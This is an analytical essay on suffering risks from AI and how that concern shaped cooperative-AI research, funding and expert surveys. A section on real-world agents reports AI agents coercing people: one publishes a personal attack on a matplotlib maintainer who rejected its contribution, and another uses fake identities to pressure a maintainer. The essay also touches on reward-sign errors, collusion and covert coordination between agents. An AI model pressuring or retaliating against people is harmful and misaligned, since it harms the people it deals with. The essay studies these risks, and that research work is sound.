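In 2019, OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning a language model on people's ratings of its text when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The model kept writing fluently, but it learned to produce the kind of text that people rated worst.

The error is a small, real example of the "near miss" that worries DiGiovanni. A system trained on human ratings already contains a detailed measure of what people dislike, and a single reversed sign can make the system pursue those things. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that opposed preferences should be rare, but they reason as if developers picked goals at random.

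The case is much weaker as evidence about a powerful AI. The ratings concerned the quality of text, not suffering, and the researchers could correct the code. A system with a fully reversed reward would probably behave so badly from the start that its developers would stop it. Mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected if they reverse only part of a goal, or take effect only in situations the developers never test.

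### Coercion by agents in the real world

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case like its blackmail scenario, but by the following summer Lynch and colleagues could cite a broadly similar one. An autonomous AI agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, after he rejected its contribution. Lynch and colleagues interpret the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

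Such cases show that AI agents can try to coerce people even when no researcher has designed the situation for that purpose. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the agents that accept a rejection and move on, and a public attack is far more likely to attract attention. They are also weak evidence about harm on a much larger scale. An agent needs only a place to publish to damage one person's reputation, while an s-risk would require controlling enormous resources for a long time.

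The motive is also uncertain. In the matplotlib case, the agent harmed the maintainer after he had refused, without first threatening to do so. A vengeful agent would do this, but a strategic one might too, to force him to reconsider. Its owner's instructions may have encouraged the aggression, or it may have imitated quarrels between programmers that it had learned from the internet. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the agent's instructions, a record of its reasoning, and evidence of whether it kept attacking people after it had nothing left to gain.

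## How the concern produced research on cooperative AI

People worried about s-risks had been organising research on conflict between AI systems for more than six years by the time AI agents were putting pressure on software maintainers in 2026. They wrote an early research agenda on the subject, and a donor that supports them funded a foundation for cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can find and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements with each other and with people. As the work spread to universities and AI companies, references to suffering became rare.

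### Clifton's research agenda

The central document is Jesse Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Clifton was then a doctoral student in statistics and worked part-time for the Effective Altruism Foundation, the charity that ran the Foundational Research Institute. In its plans for 2020, the charity quoted the agenda's preface, which ranks s-risks from conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of all s-risks. According to the preface, threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI systems or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The only precedent in the quoted passage is the Cold War, which supports the claim that threats can endanger civilisation but not the claim that they cause more suffering than malevolence or accidents would.

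Clifton divided the problem into six areas. The part on strategy is about who will hold power when transformative AI arrives. A single dominant actor would have no equal to fight, which seems to favour concentrating power. But scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest, and an attempt to concentrate AI capabilities could start an arms race. Clifton also asks when it helps for rivals to watch each other closely. A country that monitors its rival can spot a doomsday device before it is finished. But being watched can also encourage reckless commitments, since a driver in a game of Chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets might show what threateners gain and what makes a target vulnerable.

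The part on credibility is about how AI will change the ability to make believable promises and threats. AI systems lack some human signals, such as visible anger, but they may be able to read each other's code. Even that may not be enough to make a promise or threat believable. In one of Clifton's examples, two robots play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can check that the other will press the button its program selects.

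A third area covers ways of bargaining that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents would prefer to fighting. One proposal is surrogate goals. Another is for each side to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular compromise. In a version of Chicken, for example, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side. If only one side commits to a threat, it gains 1 and the other loses 1, and if both commit, each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits 10% of the time. Committing is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as holding back, and both threats are carried out in one game out of 100. Both sides would do better with the conditional commitment, provided the compromise leaves each with more than −0.1. Clifton calls the method brittle because it fails if the two sides have different compromises in mind.

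Clifton also wanted experiments with existing machine-learning systems. One question is whether agents that learn by interacting with each other will come to punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, as people do. Another is whether developers can use the usual methods of searching for bad behaviour to detect a tendency to make destructive threats, or need special methods.

The fifth area concerns people who act through AI delegates. A threatener could attack the delegate's resources or whatever its owner values most, and Clifton thinks the second kind of threat might be much worse. He therefore suggests studying how to steer threateners towards the delegate's resources, and writing practical bargaining advice for people who oversee AI systems.

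The last area is the theory of rational choice, including a puzzle adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by choosing D. But if all 20 choose C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if all choose D, each gets $5. If the participants think so alike that one person's choice is strong evidence of the others' choices, choosing C may be rational. AI systems with similar code could cooperate for the same reason without ever communicating, which is known as *acausal* cooperation. Clifton acknowledges that such theory may be of little use for understanding the AI systems that people actually build.

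In the agenda, Clifton also warns that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more common and more effective, and notes that some critics think applying idealised game theory to Cold War strategy did more harm than good. Clifton therefore includes the dangers of this research as a research topic.

### A name without suffering

In March 2020 the Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It explained that people found the old name confusing and too grand for a small group, and that British law restricts the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The group had moved from Berlin to London to be near other researchers there and in Oxford, and had made Clifton its research director.

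Staff and supporters suggested more than 600 names. They chose one that did not mention suffering, because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with charity or activism on present-day problems. The word remained in the tagline and mission statement.

The new name was part of a longer effort to get along with longtermists who worked mainly on extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the two camps had hardly collaborated before 2018. After asking for feedback, the charity reduced its public moral advocacy and put more effort into research. In 2019 it worked on communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In his guidelines, Beckstead encouraged other longtermists to mention ideas that mattered to people concerned about s-risks. In its own guidelines, the charity asked writers to discuss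 pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, and to consider stressing moral uncertainty, cooperation and practical questions. One aim was to ensure that readers who adopted the charity's priorities also shared its rejection of violence.

The charity expected the guidelines to attract major funders, and cited a grant of $1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and it later said it should have sought more feedback and published the full guidelines sooner. The tone of its events changed too. In May 2019, 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI attended its workshop near San Francisco, titled "Preventing disvalue from AI".

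### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Machine-learning researchers were already studying cooperation before Clifton wrote the agenda. Clifton cites 2017 work by Google DeepMind researcher Joel Leibo and his colleagues, who designed games in which learning agents might fight over scarce resources or fail to coordinate. Clifton also cites LOLA (*learning with opponent-learning awareness*), a 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in which an agent accounts for how its actions will affect what the other agent learns.

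*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposed making such work a field of its own. Its examples range from driving on motorways and scheduling meetings to peace and preparing for pandemics. Most of the paper covers four things agents need to cooperate: understanding each other, communicating, making commitments, and building institutions. Another section discusses possible harms. The DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel helped write two of the papers that launched the field, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

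In a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, Allan Dafoe, a specialist in AI governance, and colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a new charity to support this research. It started with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Its five prospective trustees included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic.

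The funder is a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. According to pages on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, it began in 2019 under another name and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. The forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page puts its 2025 grants at about $30 million and lists early investments in Anthropic.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University led by Vincent Conitzer, the computer scientist who co-wrote the first formal paper on SPIs with Oesterheld. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, the funder would give the laboratory another $3 million directly. The foundation also helped Foerster set up a research group at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher.

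By July 2025, the foundation had published descriptions of 17 grants, worth about $3.7 million in total. Conitzer's laboratory was due to receive $3.5 million from the foundation and its funder together, more than the other 16 grants combined. The only other grant of $500,000 on the list went to Stanford psychologists and computer scientists studying how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. Other grants paid for research on negotiation by language models, how selfish agents develop norms, and combining several people's preferences in a single AI system.

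Few of these projects deal directly with threats or malice. Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University received 639,830 Swedish kronor (a little under $70,000) to develop ways of measuring AI systems' ability to coerce. This is difficult partly because the same abilities can support cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation also gave the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 for a project on spite and other goals that concern other agents' preferences. The aim is to find out whether putting more examples of a goal in a model's training data makes the model more likely to acquire it during later reinforcement learning. These two grants make up less than 5% of the money on the list.

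### Where suffering drops out

The stated purposes of these organisations and projects change as one follows the money and ideas from the s-risk researchers to the universities.

| Organisation or project | Stated purpose | Mentions suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation, plans for 2020 | Reducing risks of astronomical suffering | Yes |
| Clifton, main text of the agenda | Preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems | No |
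| Center for Emerging Risk Research, 2021 | Improving the quality of life of future generations | No |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | Improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity | No |
| Conitzer's laboratory | Understanding how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems | No |
| Hatz's project | Measuring coercive abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | No |
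| Center on Long-Term Risk's project on spite | Learning to train AI systems with cooperative dispositions | No |

The change begins between the agenda's preface and its main text. Clifton's main term, "cooperation failure", covers war, coercion and any long-lasting waste of value, whether or not anyone suffers. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the work at Conitzer's laboratory in almost the same words, which suggests that Clifton's concern reached the laboratory without the word "suffering". In the last row, an organisation founded to reduce suffering received money for a project whose published description does not mention suffering.

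There are at least two plausible reasons for this. One is presentation, since the Center on Long-Term Risk openly avoided the word in its name to appeal to academics. The other is that the work serves several purposes. The Center has argued that conflict between AI systems could also cause extinction, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential, so someone who gives no special weight to suffering could still support the research. The funder doesn't say in its public statement which reason applies to its wording.

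The Cooperative AI Foundation later shortened "the benefit of all of humanity" to "the benefit of all". It explains the new phrase as a commitment to take different perspectives and values into account, and doesn't mention animals or artificial minds, though the wording could include them.

Describing the research without mentioning suffering can affect which projects get funded. For someone worried about s-risks, the most valuable research is about executed threats and spite, while someone with a general interest in cooperation might just as naturally study traffic or shared fisheries. The Center on Long-Term Risk has written that preventing only catastrophic conflict should be easier than achieving cooperation in general, but that working on the general problem may still be the best way to prevent such conflict.

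The foundation warns that the ability to understand others also helps with deception, and that an agent able to commit to a fair agreement may also be able to commit to a coercive threat. Its answer is *differential progress*, or supporting research that improves cooperation much more than it improves abilities useful for harm. Deciding which projects qualify is hard when one ability serves both purposes, and Hatz's grant funds an attempt to find measures that would help.

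### What began independently

Concern about s-risks produced Clifton's agenda and the early work on surrogate goals and SPIs, but other work in cooperative AI had different origins. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself cites the Cooperative AI agenda and another agenda from 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), as work with other motivations. ARCHES is about AI that could cause human extinction, and it describes 29 research directions and discusses the possible harmful side effects of each. The games and learning methods from DeepMind and from Foerster are older than Clifton's agenda and came out of ordinary machine-learning research.

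The groups were in contact, though. DeepMind researchers came to the 2019 workshop, Clifton's agenda draws on Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance, and David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, commented on Clifton's drafts. Any of the groups could have influenced the others, but the published documents don't show how much anyone changed their plans as a result.

The funding is easier to trace than the ideas. Macroscopic Ventures also funds the Center on Long-Term Risk. The EA Forum's page on Macroscopic lists its priorities as misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, the welfare of AI systems, and conflict, which it aims to reduce partly through cooperative AI. The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 included work on all three as ways of reducing s-risks. Clifton, who led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, is now a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of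 the Cooperative AI Foundation.

This is good circumstantial evidence that concern about s-risks influenced the decision to fund the foundation. It is not proof, because Clifton took up these positions years after 2021 and the description of the funder's priorities dates from 2026. An earlier hint is that the 2020 plans mention approaching academics and preparing for an academic research institute, and the funder committed $3 million to Conitzer's laboratory less than two years later. But the plans name neither Conitzer nor the funder.

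DeepMind would probably have continued its research on multi-agent systems without this money, since it had been doing that research for years, but a foundation with $15 million for cooperative AI would have been much less likely in 2021. The field has also grown recently because companies now deploy AI agents that interact with one another, which gives people with no interest in s-risks a practical reason to study how those agents behave.

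### The foundation since 2025

In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by its research director Lewis Hammond and colleagues. The report sorts the dangers by the agents' incentives. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents want the same thing but fail to act together, *conflict* occurs when their goals differ and they harm each other, and *collusion* occurs when they cooperate against people's interests. The report also describes seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information, difficulty in making commitments, and selection pressures from training or competition that may favour undesirable agents.

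Much of this matches the formal models of conflict, but the scope is far broader than in the s-risk literature. Collusion, for example, would include two pricing programs that quietly keep prices high, which nobody would call an s-risk. The report argues throughout that networks of agents can fail in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites the report as one of three inspirations for the foundation's next large programme, along with a paper from DeepMind and a research plan from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body.

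The foundation launched that programme in June 2026 with DeepMind, ARIA and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, with support from Google's charitable arm. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), the partners will give out up to $10 million, nearly three times the value of the 17 grants listed by July 2025. Each grant can be up to $1 million. The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, ways to oversee agents already in use, and the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments. Applications closed on 9 August, and the partners planned to announce the awards in the autumn.

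Research on commitments could be directly relevant to threats between AI systems. But the call describes the danger as coming from large populations of agents that have many different owners and share digital infrastructure. The usual s-risk scenario is a contest between a few extremely powerful systems, and results about crowded online markets may not apply to it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is also training new researchers. It received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships, 35% more than the year before (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). One new fellow will study the internal mechanisms that let agents coordinate in secret, and another will build a testbed with decoy agents to expose collusion.

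In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive. In the advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation acknowledges that its research priorities, and even its understanding of what cooperative AI means, may have to change because advanced agents are arriving sooner than it had expected. It also asks the new head to find a wider range of donors. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation chose Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, to start in October 2026. If other donors come to provide most of the money, the original funder's priorities will probably have less influence on what the foundation supports.

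### The Center on Long-Term Risk since 2020

In the first years after Clifton's agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk tried to turn it into machine-learning research. One working paper, by Stastny and colleagues, deals with games with several cooperative outcomes, where each player prefers a different one. They used LOLA to train pairs of agents on one such game, the battle of the sexes. Agents from the same training run did well together. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, to imitate systems from different developers, the agents often reached outcomes worse for both than an available alternative. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate runs did not have this problem, because mutual cooperation is the obvious goal for both.

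A developer who tests a system only against copies of itself could therefore miss the problem. As a partial solution, Stastny and colleagues had agents learn several ways of dividing the gains and then use a procedure to choose between them. The group also worked on *collaborative game specification*, in which agents agree on a common description of their dispute before negotiating, including how likely each thinks it is that a threat is credible. This would remove some misunderstandings, but the agents could still make incompatible demands.

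The Center on Long-Term Risk became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. It cut its budget sharply in 2023 because of a funding shortfall (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Transparency*). Some of its former summer fellows moved to other longtermist organisations, including Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. This spread knowledge of s-risks to other groups, but the Center lost people it had trained.

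For 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned research that outsiders could easily understand and that would help it work with AI companies. Its *2025 Plans* lists three candidates: the personas that language models adopt, the behaviour of models in long interactions with each other, and AI assistants for strategic research. The organisation chose personas, and this programme produced the collaboration on emergent misalignment and the work on inoculation prompting. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on it. Personas are further from Clifton's original subject than negotiation between models, but they bear on whether an AI system might want to cause suffering.

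Clifton stepped down as executive director in January of the same year, and Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed, with Niels Warncke leading the experimental research. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it neglected much of its community-building during the transition, although it still ran its summer fellowship and hired one of the fellows, Daniel Tan, who worked on inoculation prompting.

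Its conceptual research now concentrates on SPIs and on what it calls acausal safety, which means preventing serious mistakes by AI systems that reason about agents they can't communicate with, as in Hofstadter's puzzle. The staff have begun drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use SPIs, and they planned to turn these into specific requests to AI companies during 2026. DiGiovanni's SPI agenda, published that year, explains the reasoning behind such requests. The organisation has also looked for cases where promoting SPIs could make AI systems less likely to use them.

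A separate programme on "strategic readiness" studies when attempts to reduce s-risks are likely to help and when they might backfire. Much of this work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. For 2026, the organisation sought $400,000 to hire up to three experimental researchers, a researcher for the strategic work and a community coordinator. The Effective Altruism Foundation, where Clifton wrote the agenda, stopped operating in 2025.

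## How widely the priority is shared

Only a small minority of people who work on AI risk seem to prioritize s-risks. The evidence comes mainly from rankings of problems and rough estimates of how many people work on each. Surveys of AI experts are of limited help because their main questions are about human extinction and harm to people, so respondents have no clear way to report concern about astronomical suffering.

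### Surveys of AI experts

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports those of the latest round.

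Two other surveys had smaller samples but asked in more detail about types of risk. In August 2020, 75 researchers from AI safety and governance organisations estimated how an existential catastrophe caused by AI would most likely come about. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The table lists the answer from each survey that comes closest to covering s-risks.

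| Survey | Respondents | Closest answer to an s-risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | 75 | "Other scenarios", given an existential catastrophe from AI | Median 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run impact on humanity | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
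| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 | Harm to the welfare of AI systems by 2030 | Left out of the main figures |

For the 5% figure, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. A future full of tortured minds would presumably count as extremely bad, but the answers don't show how many respondents had such a future in mind. The question was also about the effect on humanity, so respondents could reasonably have left out artificial minds, which would be most of the victims in the s-risk scenarios.

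AI Impacts also asked about extinction and severe disempowerment alone, but subtracting that estimate from the one for "extremely bad" outcomes does not give a usable probability for other extremely bad outcomes, such as s-risks. The average estimate was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though the first category is broader, so the answers are too inconsistent to subtract. *Thousands of AI Authors* infers from the similar medians that most of the "extremely bad" answers probably referred to extinction or disempowerment. That seems likely, but "disempowerment" covers very different futures, since people who have permanently lost control might live in comfort or in misery.

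The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. Few people have thought about s-risks, so answers to a single direct question about them might be even more sensitive to wording.

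Experts have become more worried about AI catastrophes in general. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, according to Portfolio, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. But even a better sample would not show how worried researchers are about s-risks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent answered two questions about AI catastrophes, drawn from four wordings, and all four are about extinction or something like it.

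In 2023, 70% of respondents also thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts gave examples of such research, including work on existential risks, formal verification, policy and how to make AI systems easier to interpret. The examples did not include suffering or cooperation between AI systems, so the result does not indicate how much support research on either would have.

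The 2020 respondents knew the debate much better, and the 135 people invited included researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of five scenarios:

- a single hostile AI system that takes over the world
- several AI systems that learn to seek influence and then escape human control
- AI systems that pursue easily measured targets instead of what people care about
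- a war between humans made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse of AI

The median estimate for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, except for "other scenarios", at 20%. "War" meant war between humans, so a respondent who expected AI systems to fight each other would probably have had to choose "other". Such conflict is unlikely to account for much of the 20%, because most of the other scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up, whereas Clifton's agenda on conflict between AI systems was already available. The starting assumption also excluded any s-risk that is not an existential catastrophe, such as a mostly happy universe with an enormous suffering minority. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

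Saeri and colleagues asked experts about nearer and more familiar harms. The experts expected the worst of these, over the five years to 2030, to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. "Competitive dynamics" here means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Such a race could lead to conflict between AI systems, but the experts did not rate threats or failed bargaining between the systems themselves.

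The researchers included the welfare of AI systems among the 24 risks, but their scale was a poor fit for it. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused comparable damage to institutions. None of the ten types of harm had an AI system as the victim. The researchers told the experts to adapt the part about human and civil rights, but several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk matters. The low profile of AI welfare in this study is therefore weak evidence of whether the experts would care about suffering machines. The study's five-year limit also excludes the distant future, which is the subject of much of the s-risk argument.

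Other AI risks are also minority concerns among experts. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose the three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had chosen at random. The standing of s-risks therefore depends on how far they fall below that level, which this survey was not designed to measure.

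### Rankings of problems and companies

80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers with a large social impact, publishes a ranking of global problems. The organisation favours problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and it cares about future generations, animals and possibly digital minds. It should therefore be more receptive to suffering risks than most institutions.

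In 2022, 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning that they might rank among the top problems if examined more thoroughly, according to an EA Forum entry edited by Pablo, MichaelA and Leo. The organisation's profile of the problem, from September of that year, is rated "Sometimes recommended". Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks among the "emerging priorities", which 80,000 Hours considers more speculative for now but potentially critical as AI develops. In autumn 2026 s-risks were still in that group, along with the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, better decision-making with AI, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI. The separate list of "core problems" included loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics and factory farming.

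The two labels mean much the same thing, so s-risks have been classed as promising but unproven for about four years. By contrast, the 2025 update added power grabs by people who control advanced AI and immediately placed them near the top of the list, though the organisation was unsure how likely or severe they would be. Being speculative therefore does not by itself keep a problem out of the top group.

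The low rank also depends on what counts as an s-risk. In its profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. But it thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, and that the amount could be vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering on that scale would count as an s-risk under the older definition. 80,000 Hours adds that so few people have studied s-risks that their likelihood is hard to judge.

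Neither group has a separate entry for conflict between AI systems, and "Great power conflict" is about states. In the s-risk profile, however, the organisation describes work on interactions between AI systems as a common way of reducing s-risks, and gives cooperative AI as an example. That link between cooperative AI and s-risks has largely disappeared from public descriptions of cooperative AI research.

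The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks AI companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June. No indicator's title mentions suffering, the welfare of AI systems, or conflict or cooperation between them. The executive summary's recommendations to companies do not mention these topics either. They call for measurable risk thresholds, independent audits, whistleblower protection and stronger limits on military use. The indicator closest to conflict is "Military Use of AI", which concerns how companies let armed forces use their systems.

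This is better evidence about what the index's designers chose to track than about what companies do. Research on threats between AI systems could earn credit under "Technical AI Safety Research", and a company could include such threats in its safety framework without any change to the indicator titles. A new indicator also might not have much effect soon, because the companies have made little progress on the catastrophic risks that the institute already grades them on. In the index's existential safety category, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

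### People and money

80,000 Hours estimates in its profile that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. The organisation estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of any kind. If the first two figures are roughly right, at least 20 people work on alignment and control for each one who works on s-risks.

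These figures are all guesses, and the one for s-risks comes from an older page than the others. The word "explicitly" probably excludes most researchers who study spite, negotiation or emergent misalignment for other reasons, as well as the universities that the Cooperative AI Foundation funds to study cooperation. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk who study language model personas could count towards both totals.

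People can consider a problem important even when few of them work on it. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours described work on AI-enabled power grabs as a new field with only a handful of people in it, and still ranked it second. It counts a shortage of workers in a problem's favour. Few people work on s-risks either, so someone who shares that approach and ranks s-risks below power grabs must think they are less likely or harder to reduce.

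Funding is harder to compare, because the published figures measure different things. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 from donors for 2026 to hire staff, cover computing and keep 12 months of reserves. Its appeal did not give a total budget, so the figure does not measure the Center's annual spending or the total that donors spend on s-risks. It still shows that the Center operates on a small scale, since a sum that would pay for a few researchers was enough to support most of its planned expansion.

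The Cooperative AI Foundation began with $15 million, 37.5 times that amount. Only part of this should count as support for work on s-risks, because few of the foundation's known grants deal directly with threats or malice, although the donor behind it shares the concern about conflict. That donor made about $30 million in grants across all its causes in 2025, so it could give far more to work on s-risks than the Center's appeal suggests.

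Even on the most generous count, spending on s-risks is small next to spending on other catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours estimates that $1 billion to $2 billion a year goes to preventing engineered pandemics, a problem it considers neglected. If the Cooperative AI Foundation had spent its entire $15 million on s-risks in a single year, that would have been 0.75% to 1.5% of the amount spent on preventing engineered pandemics.

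## Why most of the AI safety field gave it lower priority

People in AI safety and effective altruism give two main reasons for ranking s-risks below extinction. They don't weigh suffering far above happiness, and they think a future dominated by suffering is much less likely than human extinction. Other explanations have weaker support. S-risk researchers worry that their interventions could backfire and have deliberately limited what they say in public, but it is hard to show that either changed anyone else's priorities. Nobody has shown that the AI incidents of 2026 drew effort away from s-risks.

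### Values

Hardly anyone disputes that preventing s-risks would be good. As Daniel said in a 2017 talk, the harder question is whether it does more good than any other use of the same time and money.

The priority people give s-risks depends on what they compare them with. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future as avoiding outcomes of roughly zero value, namely human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI. This approach leaves out s-risks, which involve outcomes worse than zero. MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, wants more work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, but his goal is a "truly great" future rather than the avoidance of terrible ones.

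Counting an AI takeover as zero in value also means predicting that the AI would create few minds that can suffer, or that the good and bad experiences would roughly cancel out.

Some of the best evidence that values affect how much priority people give s-risks comes from s-risk researchers. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* on behalf of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), where Clifton wrote the research agenda on conflict. They state that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. They therefore think the best case for prioritising s-risks rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people work on the problem. Someone who shares their forecast but not their moral assumptions has much less reason to prioritise s-risks.

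Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety researchers on how they weigh happiness against suffering. The evidence comes from prominent writers and organisations, whose views may differ from those of the wider field.

Gloor replies that people need not accept suffering-focused ethics to give s-risks some attention. He compares longtermists who want a vast, happy population to parents who want many children. Those parents have a duty to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children ends up predictably miserable. He also argues that a community whose members hold different values can cooperate by dividing its efforts among those values. Both arguments support giving s-risks a share of the field's resources, but neither shows that s-risks should rank alongside extinction.

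### Likelihood

Someone can think an s-risk would be worse than extinction and still give it lower priority because it seems much less likely. One participant in an online discussion considered s-risks perhaps twice as bad as extinction. If extinction had a 10% chance and an s-risk had a 0.1% chance, an s-risk twice as bad would account for one-fiftieth as much expected harm. It would have to be 100 times as bad as extinction for the expected harms to be equal.

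80,000 Hours says it focuses more on extinction partly because it considers outcomes worse than extinction unlikely. It suggests there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. It also knows of fewer promising opportunities to work on s-risks.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, gave a more detailed argument in its 2020 review of Clifton's agenda. The newsletter's editor saw few plausible routes to an s-risk. The editor argued that an AI that doesn't care about people might find it useful for them to be gone, but that it would be surprising if their suffering were useful to it. The editor also saw little reason to expect an AI that actively wanted people to suffer.

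The same review called conflict and executed threats the most plausible route to such an outcome, and said the agenda addressed neglected problems. The editor thought it made sense to focus on the agenda for someone who considers s-risks overwhelmingly worse than extinction. For someone who considers them only somewhat worse, the editor recommended work on the danger from AI systems that are indifferent to people, which seemed both more likely and easier to tackle with technical research.

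Another contributor, who had summarised the agenda for the newsletter, was more enthusiastic. They worried more about AI systems that behave badly in unfamiliar situations and resist correction, but thought research on cooperation would be useful in many scenarios and under most value systems.

One reader objected that the editor's argument missed much of what "suffering risk" then covered. If an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01% of its resources to simulate nature or run realistic video games with suffering characters, the total suffering could vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The editor agreed and said the argument was about futures in which powerful agents deliberately cause suffering on a large scale. The reader added that suffering that took up only a small share of resources might be unusually easy to prevent, because a few people who cared strongly could persuade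 a society that had little reason to resist.

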